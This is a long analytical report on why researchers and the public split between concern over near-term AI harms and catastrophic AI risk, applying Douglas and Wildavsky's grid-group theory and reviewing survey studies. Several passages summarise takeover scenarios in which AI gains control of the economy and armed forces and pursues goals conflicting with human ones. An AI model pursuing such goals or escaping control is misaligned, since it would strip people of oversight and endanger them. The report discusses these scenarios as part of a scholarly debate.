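# Why people split over near-term AI harms and catastrophic AI risk

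## The two concerns and the three disagreements behind them

Some people worry mainly about the near-term harms of artificial intelligence (AI), the damage that AI systems already do or are about to do, such as discrimination, job loss, misinformation and surveillance. Others worry mainly about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes death or loss of control on a vast scale. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses power over its own future. A person can worry about both near-term harms and catastrophic risk, but since 2023 researchers and campaigners have argued in public, often bitterly, over which deserves priority.

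A scandal in the Netherlands is an example of a near-term harm. The Dutch tax authority used AI systems to draw up risk profiles, wrongly accused families of fraud based on those profiles and demanded large sums back. Brauner and Chan (2023) write in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that this pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty. Catastrophic risk has no comparable case, so its examples are scenarios. In Brauner and Chan's scenario, competing companies replace expensive human workers with AI, skimp on safety testing and give the systems more and more freedom to act. In time AI controls much of the economy and the armed forces. If its goals then conflict with human ones, people could end up powerless or extinct.

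Two communities of researchers and advocates have formed around these concerns. AI ethics centres on fairness, accountability and present harms. It grew out of work on biased algorithms and the social study of science and technology, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) explain in *Views on AI aren't binary*. AI safety centres on controlling advanced AI and preventing catastrophe. Its best-known problem is alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Many people in AI safety came to it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

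The names for the two concerns fit badly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, write that many safety researchers would probably define their field as the effort to reduce harm from AI systems. That definition would include bias and privacy, yet the same researchers often treat those topics as marginal. "Near-term" is misleading because discrimination will not go away soon, and Bristow and colleagues note that the word can sound belittling. Its usual opposite, "long-term", now fits even less well. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposed dropping it because many experts had come to expect the decisive advances within ten years.

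### How the quarrel became public

The tension is older than 2023, but an open letter of 22 March that year brought it into the news. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. Two of the letter's four rhetorical questions concern propaganda and the automation of jobs, and the other two concern nonhuman minds that might replace people and the loss of control over civilization. Its footnotes include "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models that is among the best-known works in AI ethics.

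Margaret Mitchell and her three co-authors on that paper objected to the letter. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". In a joint statement, which Fox Business quoted in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four endorsed some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

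Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, made a more detailed objection in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, work and safety were the right topics, but disputed the version of each problem that the signatories had chosen. On misinformation, they pointed to careless use rather than floods of propaganda, citing the news site CNET, which had found errors in 41 of 77 articles that an automated tool helped to write. On work, they were concerned with workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour, rather than the end of all jobs. On safety, they focused on security holes in chatbots already on sale rather than the loss of civilization.

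On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the pioneering researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also calls it crucial to address the harms people already feel. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, a co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, replied in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography rather than an imagined extinction.

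### What each side holds against the other

People in AI ethics mainly object that attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention to near-term harms, a claim called the distraction hypothesis. The reasoning, as Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe it in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, is that talent, money and attention are finite, so whatever goes to improbable disasters does not go to people whom AI is hurting now, many of them already marginalized. The hypothesis is empirical, and the early studies that Häggström reviews provide some evidence against it.

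Several other grievances don't depend on the distraction hypothesis being true. Bristow and colleagues list the complaints that safety researchers put probabilities on catastrophe without evidence, that they come from a narrow and privileged slice of society, and that their warnings help the companies they warn about. Talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful, and it lets an executive call for rules on future systems while escaping rules on present ones. Timnit Gebru, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and trace AI safety to a family of futurist movements with roots in eugenics. Some grievances are also personal. In a letter published by the advocacy group Free Press, critics of the technology industry describe losing work for speaking out, and then seeing officials treat their concerns as negligible because they were not science fiction.

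Some people in AI ethics acknowledge the risk of catastrophe. Janet Haven, of the research institute Data & Society, conceded in a statement to the US Senate that a doomsday situation "is, to be sure, a risk", but she argued that legislators had no real-world evidence to justify giving it their undivided attention.

The newest version of the complaint is Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026), which used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it central. The growth is striking, but the finding about race is weaker than it looks. Each paper could go into only one category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would almost automatically have been counted as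 ethics. *Whose Safety?* has better evidence from the frameworks in which AI companies set out the dangers that would make them hold back a model. Most of these have triggers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and none for discrimination.

People in AI safety seldom object to the work that AI ethics does, but they do object to the way some of its members dismiss theirs. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and Häggström complains that such dismissals rarely come with an argument. The argument he wants answered is that a machine could far exceed humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world, and that people may build one fairly soon. Unless they make sure that its goals match human values, it may put other goals first. Anyone persuaded by this will see an exclusive focus on present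 harms as rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic, a comparison that Bristow and colleagues record. Safety researchers also resent being accused of following a corrupt ideology, which they regard as a way of avoiding the argument.

Häggström expected to find the AI ethics and AI safety communities telling each other to be quiet about equally often, but he found that the calls to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He is open about belonging mostly to the safety side. A less flattering explanation of the pattern is that the safety community already has governments' attention, so it can ignore its critics instead of asking them to be quiet. The signatories of the Free Press letter describe something similar.

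Selective quotation can make the two sides seem further apart than they are. Hinton told *Rolling Stone* in 2023 that he thought the possibility of machines replacing humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", but added in the same sentence that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Silva and Oduro leave out the second part, and Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of doing the same. The full sentence still ranks replacement as the greater threat, so the disagreement is real, but a reader of the shortened version would think Hinton did not care about bias and discrimination.

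### Why two camps are too few

Some people hold both concerns. Alan Chan helped collect signatures for the extinction statement and also signed a 2023 statement from the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main AI ethics conference. In the FAccT statement, scholars urged policymakers to use the tools that research on present harms had already produced. Haydn Belfield, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, signed it too, as did Gebru. VentureBeat reported that Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser and another signatory, wrote at the time that present harms and uncertain future hazards both warranted urgent attention.

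Brauner and Chan argue that near-term and catastrophic harms have common causes. They cite an American health system's algorithm that was meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but whose designers used past spending as a stand-in for need. Because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them, though nobody intended it to. Brauner and Chan see this as a small instance of the problem that alarms safety researchers, in which a system optimizes for the wrong target. The solutions still differ, since auditing a hospital's algorithm is a different job from keeping control of a machine more intelligent than its auditors, and Brauner and Chan admit that the two kinds of work sometimes diverge.

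Other people hold neither concern. Häggström calls them accelerationists, and names the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Their greatest fear is that caution and regulation will delay the benefits of AI. In a public debate in June 2023, LeCun sided with Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, in arguing that existential risk from AI was not real. Häggström would like the ethics and safety communities to unite against the accelerationists. Torres instead groups safety with acceleration, arguing that both communities grew from the same futurist movements.

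Most researchers take no part in the dispute, and the two fields usually seem indifferent to each other rather than hostile. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, assembled 3,555 papers from both fields and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field. By their measure, 95.4% did not engage substantially, and only 32 were attempts to discredit the other field. Journals and proceedings probably understate the hostility, because much of it appears in open letters and on social media.

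### Three disagreements

People use the word "divide" for at least three disagreements. Research communities disagree over which AI dangers matter most, and so do members of the public. Political groups disagree over a different question, which is how worried to be about AI at all.

How a person ranks the two dangers is distinct from how worried they are overall. Suppose people rate their concern about near-term harms, *n*, and about catastrophic risk, *c*, each from 0 to 10. The difference *n* − *c* gives a person's ranking, and the average of the two ratings gives their overall level of worry. Someone with *n* = 8 and *c* = 4 is as worried as someone with *n* = 4 and *c* = 8 but ranks the dangers in the opposite order. Someone with *n* = 5 and *c* = 1 ranks them the same way as the first person, and by the same margin, but is half as worried.

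Advocates on both sides have used the level of public worry about a danger as evidence of how the public ranks it. Haven supported her case for putting present harms first by noting that most Americans worry about AI in hiring and in health care. The Center for AI Safety supported its statement with a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. These findings are consistent with each other, and neither shows which danger the public would put first. Nor does a February 2026 poll published by the campaign behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, in which voters across the political spectrum rejected rapid and lightly regulated development. That poll bears on whether parties differ in their worry, though the campaign chose the wording.

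The distinction matters most when explaining what causes the split, because a cause can affect one group and not another. Conferences, grants and co-authors shape researchers, and co-authorship records are good evidence about them. Hardly any voters have attended FAccT or applied for an alignment grant. Whatever keeps the research communities apart could still affect voters indirectly, through the experts they see on the news, but that claim needs its own evidence.

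Party politics could work differently. If a party's leaders mock all talk of AI danger, their supporters may lower both *n* and *c*, which widens the gap between parties without changing how anyone ranks the two concerns. If the leaders mock only talk of bias, only *n* falls, and the parties come to disagree about ranking as well as about how much to worry. In 2024, Bristow and colleagues still found people on both the left and the right who took uncontrollable AI seriously, and people on both sides who did not. Party loyalty was therefore a poor explanation of the researchers' quarrel at that time, though it may have influenced voters since.

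Häggström offers a subtler political explanation, which he labels speculation. He suggests that many AI ethicists see social problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalized groups, and that a disaster that kills everyone alike is hard to fit into that picture. Even if he is right about the ethicists, it would not follow that left-leaning voters fear extinction less than right-leaning voters do, because most left-leaning voters have never had to reconcile that picture with extinction risk in their work.

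## How grid-group theory says people choose what to fear

Häggström speculates that a disaster that kills everyone alike fits badly into many AI ethicists' picture of society. This idea resembles an older, more general theory of fear. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky tried to explain why concern about pollution had spread so suddenly in the West, above all in the United States. They argued that people notice dangers when doing so supports the way they want to live with others. Wildavsky developed the theory with Michael Thompson and Richard Ellis in *Cultural Theory* (1990). It is now called cultural theory, or grid-group theory after its two dimensions.

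If the theory is right, people who rank AI's dangers differently also disagree about how to organise society, and better evidence about AI will resolve less of their disagreement than they expect.

### Why some dangers get attention

*Risk and Culture* describes a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but worried mainly about barrenness, bronchitis and lightning. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books retold the example in 1982 and asked whether Americans' own list of fears is any less odd.

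Wildavsky (1982), in *Pollution as Moral Coercion*, argues that nobody could choose which dangers to fear from evidence alone. There are far more possible dangers than anyone can attend to, experts disagree about many of them, and others are still unknown, as the danger of asbestos once was. General timidity doesn't explain the choice either, because people who most fear a foreign attack tend to worry less about pollution, and people who want tough action against violent crime tend to worry less about unequal incomes. Wildavsky concludes that what people fear depends on which way of life they want to protect.

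In grid-group theory, blame connects what people fear to the way of life they favor. If a factory's smoke makes people ill, someone is at fault and others have grounds to restrict the factory. People who already think corporations are too powerful will welcome that conclusion, while people who admire free enterprise have a reason to doubt it. The theory therefore predicts that people will believe in dangers that discredit rival ways of life and play down dangers that discredit their own. Douglas and Wildavsky called disputes about risk part of an "ongoing debate about the ideal society", a phrase that the Yale law professor Dan Kahan quotes in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*.

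A belief about danger can help maintain a social arrangement even when it is false. The Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, believe that cows will suffer unless people who eat vegetables fast for twelve hours before drinking milk. This rule prevents the neighbouring farmers from keeping cows, which leaves the Hima in charge of the herds.

### Grid, group and the four worldviews

Douglas classified ways of life by two measures, grid and group. Grid is how much fixed roles and rules constrain what a person may do. In a high-grid family, for example, the youngest child goes to bed first and nobody discusses it, while in a low-grid family each child negotiates. Group is how much a person's life is tied to a collective with clear boundaries. Douglas's lecture *A History of Grid and Group Cultural Theory*, from her last years, illustrates group with religion. Someone who attends services once a year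 is low on the scale, and a nun in a convent is high.

Each measure can be high or low, which gives four combinations, each with its own worldview, or preferred way of organising society. High grid and high group make a hierarchy, such as an army or a civil service, where everyone belongs to the whole and has a fixed place in it. People with a hierarchical worldview defend rank, expertise and order. Low grid with high group is egalitarian, as in a commune or a protest group whose members are deeply committed but take orders from nobody. Egalitarians distrust inequality and the institutions that create it.

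Where grid and group are both low, people are free to bargain and compete, and individualists think society works best that way. Where grid is high and group is low, people must follow other people's rules without a group to support them. Douglas's examples include prisoners, the very poor and the Queen of England, whom protocol constrained. Fatalists in this position see little point in trying to change anything.

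*The role of worldviews in the governance of sustainable mobility* (Chuang, Manley and Petersen, 2020) summarizes what researchers expect people with each worldview to fear. Egalitarians fear harm from technology and damage to the environment, and see the abuse of nature as similar to the exploitation of the poor. Hierarchists fear deviant behaviour that weakens social norms. Individualists fear war, which disrupts markets and personal freedom. No worldview makes people more fearful in general.

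Fatalism is the weakest part of the scheme. Chuang and colleagues left it out of their analysis because earlier research had found that it explained little about environmental attitudes. Kahan admits he never understood why high grid and low group should produce fatalists. He thinks the combination better describes a cowboy in a cigarette advertisement, who resents outside interference but runs his ranch by strict rank.

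*Cultural Theory* added the idea that all the worldviews exist within any community and define themselves against one another. According to Douglas, people stay enthusiastic about their own culture by accusing the others of moral failure. She concluded that in such disputes, including the one over global warming, each side pays for research into new facts, but no new facts will resolve the issue.

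### Four views of nature

Each worldview also includes a view of nature that makes its way of living look prudent. Chuang and colleagues illustrate these views with a ball. Egalitarians see nature as fragile, like a ball on top of a mound. They think a slight push brings catastrophe, so everyone must show restraint. Individualists see nature as robust, like a ball that always rolls back however far someone pushes it, so they think people may experiment freely.

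Hierarchists see nature as robust within limits, like a ball that returns to the centre of a valley as long as it stays inside. They think society needs experts to find the valley's edge and officials to keep people away from it. Fatalists see nature as capricious. They think planning is useless because nobody can tell where the ball will go.

Some evidence suggests that people's ideas about nature affect which hazards worry them. Siegrist and Berthold (2024), in *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature*, surveyed 531 people in Germany about whether nature is benevolent and harmonious until humans disturb it. People who agreed more strongly tended to see more risk in man-made hazards such as pesticides. The association was weaker for natural hazards such as lightning. However, one of the statements used to measure this Romantic view already involved a choice between nature and technology,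 which probably inflated the association. The survey also measured a single view of nature, which differs from all four in the theory.

### The case of the environmental movement

Douglas and Wildavsky's main evidence was American environmentalism. They contrasted a centre of public and private institutions that held power with a border of voluntary groups that criticized it. Two of their chapters are titled "The Center is Complacent" and "The Border is Alarmed".

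They called the egalitarian groups on the border "sects", whether religious or not. A sect's members can leave at any time, and because the sect rejects rank, no leader has the authority to stop them. A terrible threat from outside helps hold them together, especially one too large for small repairs. People can mend a broken machine or replace a defective technology, Wildavsky writes, but a threat to human life seems to demand a radical change in society. He called this habit of bringing immense future risks into the present the "Armageddon complex". The dangers that best suit this habit are "hidden, involuntary, and irreversible", because people cannot notice them, agree to them or recover from them.

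The Sierra Club, an old conservation group with a settled hierarchy, grew rapidly under a vigorous leader. Traditional members feared that growth would change the club's character, and they won a vote on the matter. The leader left and founded Friends of the Earth, which was officially egalitarian. Douglas and Wildavsky found that the Sierra Club would compromise between conservation and economic demands, while Friends of the Earth and the anti-nuclear Clamshell Alliance tended to stress potential disaster.

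Groups within the same movement warned of different dangers, which suggests that organisation influences what people fear, but the comparison does not show that organisation came first. The departing leader may already have held more alarming views and then built an organisation to suit them. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books enjoyed the book's anecdotes but called its theory "scanty and ill-tested".

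### Deriving predictions for four AI dangers

This report derives the predictions below from the rules in *Risk and Culture*, which is about pollution. They are not published findings. Published work on AI has used the theory for other purposes. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) cites it to explain why people's worries about AI should go together with worries about road safety. *What governs attitudes towards AI* reports that individualism and egalitarianism are important influences on attitudes to AI.

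According to grid-group theory, who fears a danger depends partly on whom it discredits and who would gain power from the remedy. Biased hiring software discredits employers and software companies, and the remedy would help the people they shut out, so egalitarians should fear it most. Individualists should play it down, arguing that a firm that turns away good workers will lose them to competitors. Hierarchists don't mind ranking people but want the ranking to follow proper rules, so they should blame the employer who skipped the checks. Fatalists should expect unfair treatment with or without software.

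The same questions give predictions for deepfakes, an AI that escapes control, and heavy regulation.

| Danger | Hierarchists | Egalitarians | Individualists | Fatalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Some fear; blame employers who skipped the checks | Strong fear; blame companies that profit from inequality | Little fear; blame a poor product that competitors will replace | Resignation; life is unfair anyway |
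| Deepfakes | Strong fear for public authority; blame forgers and lax platforms | Strong fear for powerless victims; blame platforms | Some fear of fraud; blame the individual fraudster | Resignation; nobody is trustworthy |
| AI that escapes control | Strong fear if developers defied the authorities; weak fear if the authorities approved the system | Strong fear if corporate greed is the cause; weak fear if the warning looks like corporate hype | Little fear; blame alarmists for the scare | Resignation; survival is a matter of luck |
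| Heavy regulation | Little fear; rules are the remedy | Little fear unless companies write the rules | Strong fear; blame officials and alarmists | Resignation; other people always make the rules |

The views of nature lead to similar predictions if the ball stands for society and a push stands for a mistake with AI. People who think one mistake could be fatal should want to stop dangerous projects before they start. People who think society always recovers should want to release systems and fix the faults later. People who think it recovers within limits should want experts to set thresholds and officials to grant licences.

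The theory gives fairly clear answers about hiring software and regulation, but only conditional ones about an AI that escapes control, the danger that matters most for explaining the split.

### More than one place for AI safety

According to the theory, egalitarians have good reasons to put discrimination first and to distrust talk of extinction. Company executives have endorsed the extinction warnings, and many of the proposed remedies would give experts more power. Yet in Douglas and Wildavsky's own case study, egalitarian groups warn of hidden and irreversible catastrophe. A runaway AI fits that description better than biased hiring does. Its goals could stay hidden inside a system nobody fully understands, most people would never have agreed to the risk, and nobody could reverse an extinction. A rejected job applicant may also never learn what the software did, but the employer can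 correct it and pay compensation. Some people in AI safety do stress irreversibility. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, records three speakers who argued that failures of AI safety allow no second chances.

The texts of actual organisations can be just as hard to place. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos but does not use grid and group, so assigning them to worldviews is again this report's own inference. Two are easy to place. Marc Andreessen's manifesto is individualist because it praises markets and entrepreneurs and treats regulators as obstacles. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, is egalitarian because it rejects technocratic hierarchies and wants to redistribute power to marginalized communities.

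The third manifesto comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that misaligned AI could wipe out humanity. MIRI accuses AI laboratories of not taking the problem seriously, as a sect on the border might accuse the centre, but it asks for coordinated international control and an "off switch", which sounds hierarchical. Its main values are safety and survival, not equality. MIRI could therefore be called egalitarian for how it warns people or hierarchical for what it wants done.

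If AI safety is hierarchical, the theory treats AI ethics and AI safety as rival cultures, and each should fear the dangers that discredit the other. If both are egalitarian, the theory can explain the dispute as a split within one culture, because Douglas and Wildavsky thought that sects tended to split and form new groups around newly discovered evils. Rival cultures should disagree about how far to trust officials and experts, whereas two groups from the same culture should both distrust them and disagree mainly about which danger proves them right.

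AI safety may also be too varied to fit a single worldview. The comparison between the Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth suggests looking at each organisation separately. A safety team inside a company, with managers and job grades, should be more willing to compromise than a leaderless campaign group, even if both believe that AI could cause extinction. This prediction is useful because a researcher could check how each organisation works without first reading what it says about AI.

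### Does the theory explain too much?

Critics accuse the theory of functionalism, which here means explaining a belief by its usefulness to a group. A shared fear may hold a sect together, but that benefit does not explain how any member came to be afraid. Kahan notes that such explanations have a bad reputation in social science because they seem to treat groups as having their own purposes.

One possible reply is that protest groups may form around all sorts of dangers, while only those with a unifying threat last long enough to be noticed. Nobody then has to adopt a fear for the group's sake. But selection among groups explains little about people who belong to none of them, and that includes most people with opinions about AI.

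Wildavsky replies by comparing a culture to a theory that its individual members test in daily life, and to a contract that they can abandon. The Micmac, a hunting people in eastern Canada, strictly limited how many animals they killed. After a disease that arrived with settlers nearly exterminated them, they decided that the animals had broken faith and began to kill without limit. On this account, people can give up beliefs that no longer serve them, so evidence can change beliefs more than Douglas's remark about new facts suggests. Kahan's version, cultural cognition, drops the needs of groups from the explanation and uses individual psychology to explain why people's beliefs about risk fit their groups' values.

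The theory is also little help in judging whether a danger is real. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books points out that cows do not generally get sick when the Hima eat vegetables, while most pollutants do cause discomfort or disease. Manuel Klausner, a lawyer who largely agreed with Wildavsky, objected in the same journal that many people who were not sectarian had a rational fear of the nuclear arms race. Wildavsky accepted that evidence matters and that every culture, including individualism, is a form of bias, though in his article he directs nearly all his suspicion at environmentalists. It is easy to be similarly one-sided about AI. A campaign group may benefit from fear of extinction, and an investor may benefit from dismissing it, but that does not change how likely extinction is.

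The charge that the theory fits any outcome is harder to answer. AI ethicists who fear discrimination count as egalitarians, but safety researchers who fear extinction can count as egalitarians too. Some versions of the theory are even more flexible. *Forms of social relationships in distinct cultural settings* (2016) allows for people who live under different worldviews in different parts of their lives. Steve Rayner, another cultural theorist, argued that worldviews belong to institutions and that people change them as they "flit like butterflies from context to context". An engineer could then be a hierarchist at work and an egalitarian at a protest, and a theorist could explain the engineer's fears by whichever worldview fit them.

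Some of the theory's predictions have failed, which counts in its favour because it shows that the theory doesn't fit every possible result. Douglas had assumed that leaders of egalitarian sects would worry most about members leaving. Research on Israeli fundamentalist groups found that this worry was not important there, partly because the government subsidized young members' education and exempted them from military service. Douglas accepted the correction and added a group's relations with the outside world to the theory. But each such addition makes the next failure easier to explain away.

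Kahan suggested an experiment to settle the dispute with Rayner. Researchers would measure the worldviews that prevail in different workplaces, move people between them at random and see whether their fears changed. He doubted that people's fears would change, and he knew of nobody who had tried the experiment. He also knew of no test of the claim in *Cultural Theory* that only a few ways of life can survive.

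The charge is fair against anyone who infers a worldview from a person's fears and then uses that worldview to explain the fears. It is much weaker if researchers first classify people by how they live or what kind of society they want, and only then ask what they fear about AI. Observing how people live takes long fieldwork, so most researchers have relied on questionnaires about values.

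## Measuring worldviews and testing them on attitudes to AI

Karl Dake, a doctoral student of Wildavsky's, built the first worldview questionnaire around 1990 from two opinion surveys of people in San Francisco and Oakland. Nobody had designed the surveys for this purpose, so he picked out statements that seemed to fit each worldview and combined people's answers into separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism. He later proposed a fourth scale for fatalism, with statements such as "Cooperating with others rarely works."

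Kahan has two objections to these scales. People's answers to the statements within one scale often correlate poorly, which suggests that the statements don't measure a single thing. And because each worldview has its own scale, a person can score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, as many people do. The theory then makes no definite prediction about that person, who has reason both to believe a warning about pollution and to dismiss it.

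Kahan and his collaborators therefore replaced the four scales with two axes, hierarchy-egalitarianism for grid and individualism-communitarianism for group. The full questionnaire has 30 statements, and a shorter version has six for each axis. In American samples, the answers on each axis are reasonably consistent with one another.

Suppose a respondent called Ana rates four of the statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). She gives a 2 to "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" and a 5 to a statement that discrimination against minorities is still a serious problem. Agreeing with the second statement counts towards egalitarianism, so the researcher subtracts the 5 from 7 to get a reversed score of 2. Ana's average for hierarchy is 2, well below the midpoint of 3.5. She then gives a 5 to a statement that the government interferes too much in people's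 lives and a 3, reversed to 4, to one that society must meet everyone's basic needs. Her average for individualism is 4.5. On Kahan's map she is an egalitarian and a moderate individualist.

The labels can be misleading because Kahan calls anyone low on grid an egalitarian, while Douglas reserves the word for people who are also high on group. Ana is low on both, so Douglas would simply call her an individualist.

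Some critics fault Kahan's two-axis scales for leaving out hierarchy and fatalism as worldviews in their own right. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) cite several such critiques in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, including one from 2016 by the psychologist Sander van der Linden. Some evidence from China supports the critics. In *Cultural worldviews and climate change*, Xue, Hine and colleagues gave Dake's and Kahan's statements to 515 Beijing residents, and the answers fell into four dimensions rather than two.

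Kahan had already argued that fidelity to Douglas and Wildavsky doesn't matter if the scales help to explain and predict what people believe about risk. That is a reasonable standard, but the case for the scales then depends heavily on how much they explain.

### How well worldviews predict fears

Researchers usually measure how well worldviews predict risk ratings by explained variance, the share of the differences between people's ratings that their worldview scores account for. With a single worldview scale, this is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.3 means the scale explains 9% of the variance.

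The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg was the scales' most persistent critic. In *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (1998), he put the figure at about 5% across a set of mainly European studies. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris found at most 6% in a representative sample of 1,022 people in France. Defenders of the theory blamed imprecise scales, but Sjöberg calculated that correcting for the imprecision would raise the figure only from 5% to 7%.

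Dake's scales came from California, so Sjöberg also tested them there, on 141 members of a church organization in Fresno. Like Dake's respondents, they rated how serious 36 social problems were. They also rated the risk from 51 technological and environmental hazards. On average, the scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism explained 9.3% of the differences in concern about the social problems and 3.4% of the differences in the risk ratings. Sjöberg concluded that the theory was most likely wrong. The scales also predicted people's concerns in nearly the same pattern as an ordinary measure of liberal and conservative policy views, so they may mostly measure politics.

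Even the 9.3% may be too high. Egalitarianism correlated most strongly with concern about racial injustice, at 0.59. But Dake's egalitarianism scale, as Kahan prints it, includes the statement that racial injustice is a very serious problem, so respondents were in effect answering the same question twice. The correlation between egalitarianism and concern about dangers from technology was 0.36.

In another respect, Sjöberg's analysis is fairer to the theory than it looks. The best predictor of how people rated any one hazard was how they rated all the others, since some people give high ratings to everything. That reflects how much people worry, whereas grid-group theory is about which dangers they choose to worry about. A proper test should therefore allow for people's general level of worry and see what worldviews add. Sjöberg did this, also allowing for trust and general dissatisfaction,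 and the worldview scales added 3.8 percentage points for social problems and 0.8 for risks. So the theory did badly at explaining which dangers people choose to worry about, though the sample was small and unusual.

*Cultural worldviews and environmental risk perceptions* (Xue, Hine and colleagues, 2014) combined 67 results from 15,660 people. Egalitarians tended to see more environmental risk, with a correlation of 0.25. Hierarchists and individualists tended to see less, with correlations of −0.18 and −0.17, and fatalism made no significant difference. Douglas and Wildavsky expected these directions, but the correlations explain only about 6%, 3% and 3% of the variance in perceived risk.

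If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.25 means that about 58% of people with above-average egalitarianism also see above-average environmental risk, compared with 42% of everyone else. That difference could be of some use to a campaigner addressing a large crowd, but it is too small to help someone guess what a particular neighbour fears.

Worldviews may matter more than these averages imply. In *An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception*, Jenkins, Lachlan and Osman (2024) had 973 people rate consumer products. Those with hierarchical or individualist worldviews felt less dread about the products and held users more responsible for their own safety, which fits the theory's claim that fear and blame go together. Jenkins and her colleagues accept that worldviews explain little by themselves, but argue that earlier researchers missed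 how personal characteristics combine with the type of hazard.

The other finding comes from Sjöberg's own review. Two political scientists, Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter, found that two scales of political ideology explained more than 40% of the differences in how dangerous members of elite groups, from the military to liberal media leaders, thought nuclear power was. Sjöberg suspected that their measure of risk overlapped with political attitudes, but he also thought that elites differ from one another more than ordinary people do. If he was right about elites, worldviews could separate AI ethics researchers from AI safety researchers better than they separate voters.

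### Do worldviews cause fears?

A correlation between worldviews and fears doesn't show which came first. Someone might become an egalitarian and then start to fear pollution, or fall ill from a factory's smoke and then turn against corporations. Cultural theorists have long assumed that worldviews come first.

Lord (2018), in *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions*, tried to test this assumption in the United Kingdom. The American scales worked less well there, so he first wrote British ones. He interviewed people about how they understood the statements, tried out the revised versions on 190 people, and then surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,533. The final scales had nine statements about hierarchy and six about individualism, and people's scores predicted their fears broadly in line with the theory.

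He then ran an experiment with 594 people to test whether worldviews cause fears. He reminded one group that they would die and exposed them to egalitarian ideas, expecting this to make them more egalitarian. But neither their worldview scores nor their fears differed from the control group's. Since the treatment did not shift worldviews, the experiment could not show whether such a shift would change people's fears.

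The failure is weak evidence that worldviews are stable. That would favour Kahan over Rayner in their dispute about whether people change worldviews from one setting to another. But Lord's treatment may have been too mild.

### Attitudes to AI before ChatGPT

O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues applied two of Kahan's measures to AI in April and May 2021. They surveyed 3,524 American adults, recruited online to match the population by age, gender, race and region. They also surveyed 425 students finishing a graduate AI course in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech. They call these students experts. Nearly all the students had worked in computing or another technical field, but only 12% worked directly on AI.

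Respondents answered the worldview questions before the survey mentioned AI, so that their opinions of AI would not affect those answers. They then said whether AI would benefit them and society, whether people should use it, whether it needed careful management, and whether the government should regulate it. They answered these five questions about AI in general and again about particular uses: predictive policing, automated work, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, personalized content and autonomous weapons.

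The researchers analysed the public's answers with a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions estimated together. They assumed that demographic characteristics and values influence how much benefit people expect from AI, and that all of these influence whether people support its use and governance. In the model, values can therefore affect support both directly and by changing the benefit people expect.

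To see how much values mattered, the researchers refitted the model with every path from values to attitudes set to zero. The table compares the variance explained by the two versions.

| Attitude to AI in general | Full model | Without values | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will benefit me | 27.4% | 13.4% | 14.0 |
| It will benefit society | 26.2% | 11.0% | 15.2 |
| People should use it | 47.0% | 46.1% | 0.9 |
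| It needs careful management | 23.5% | 9.0% | 14.5 |
| The government should regulate it | 20.1% | 8.4% | 11.7 |

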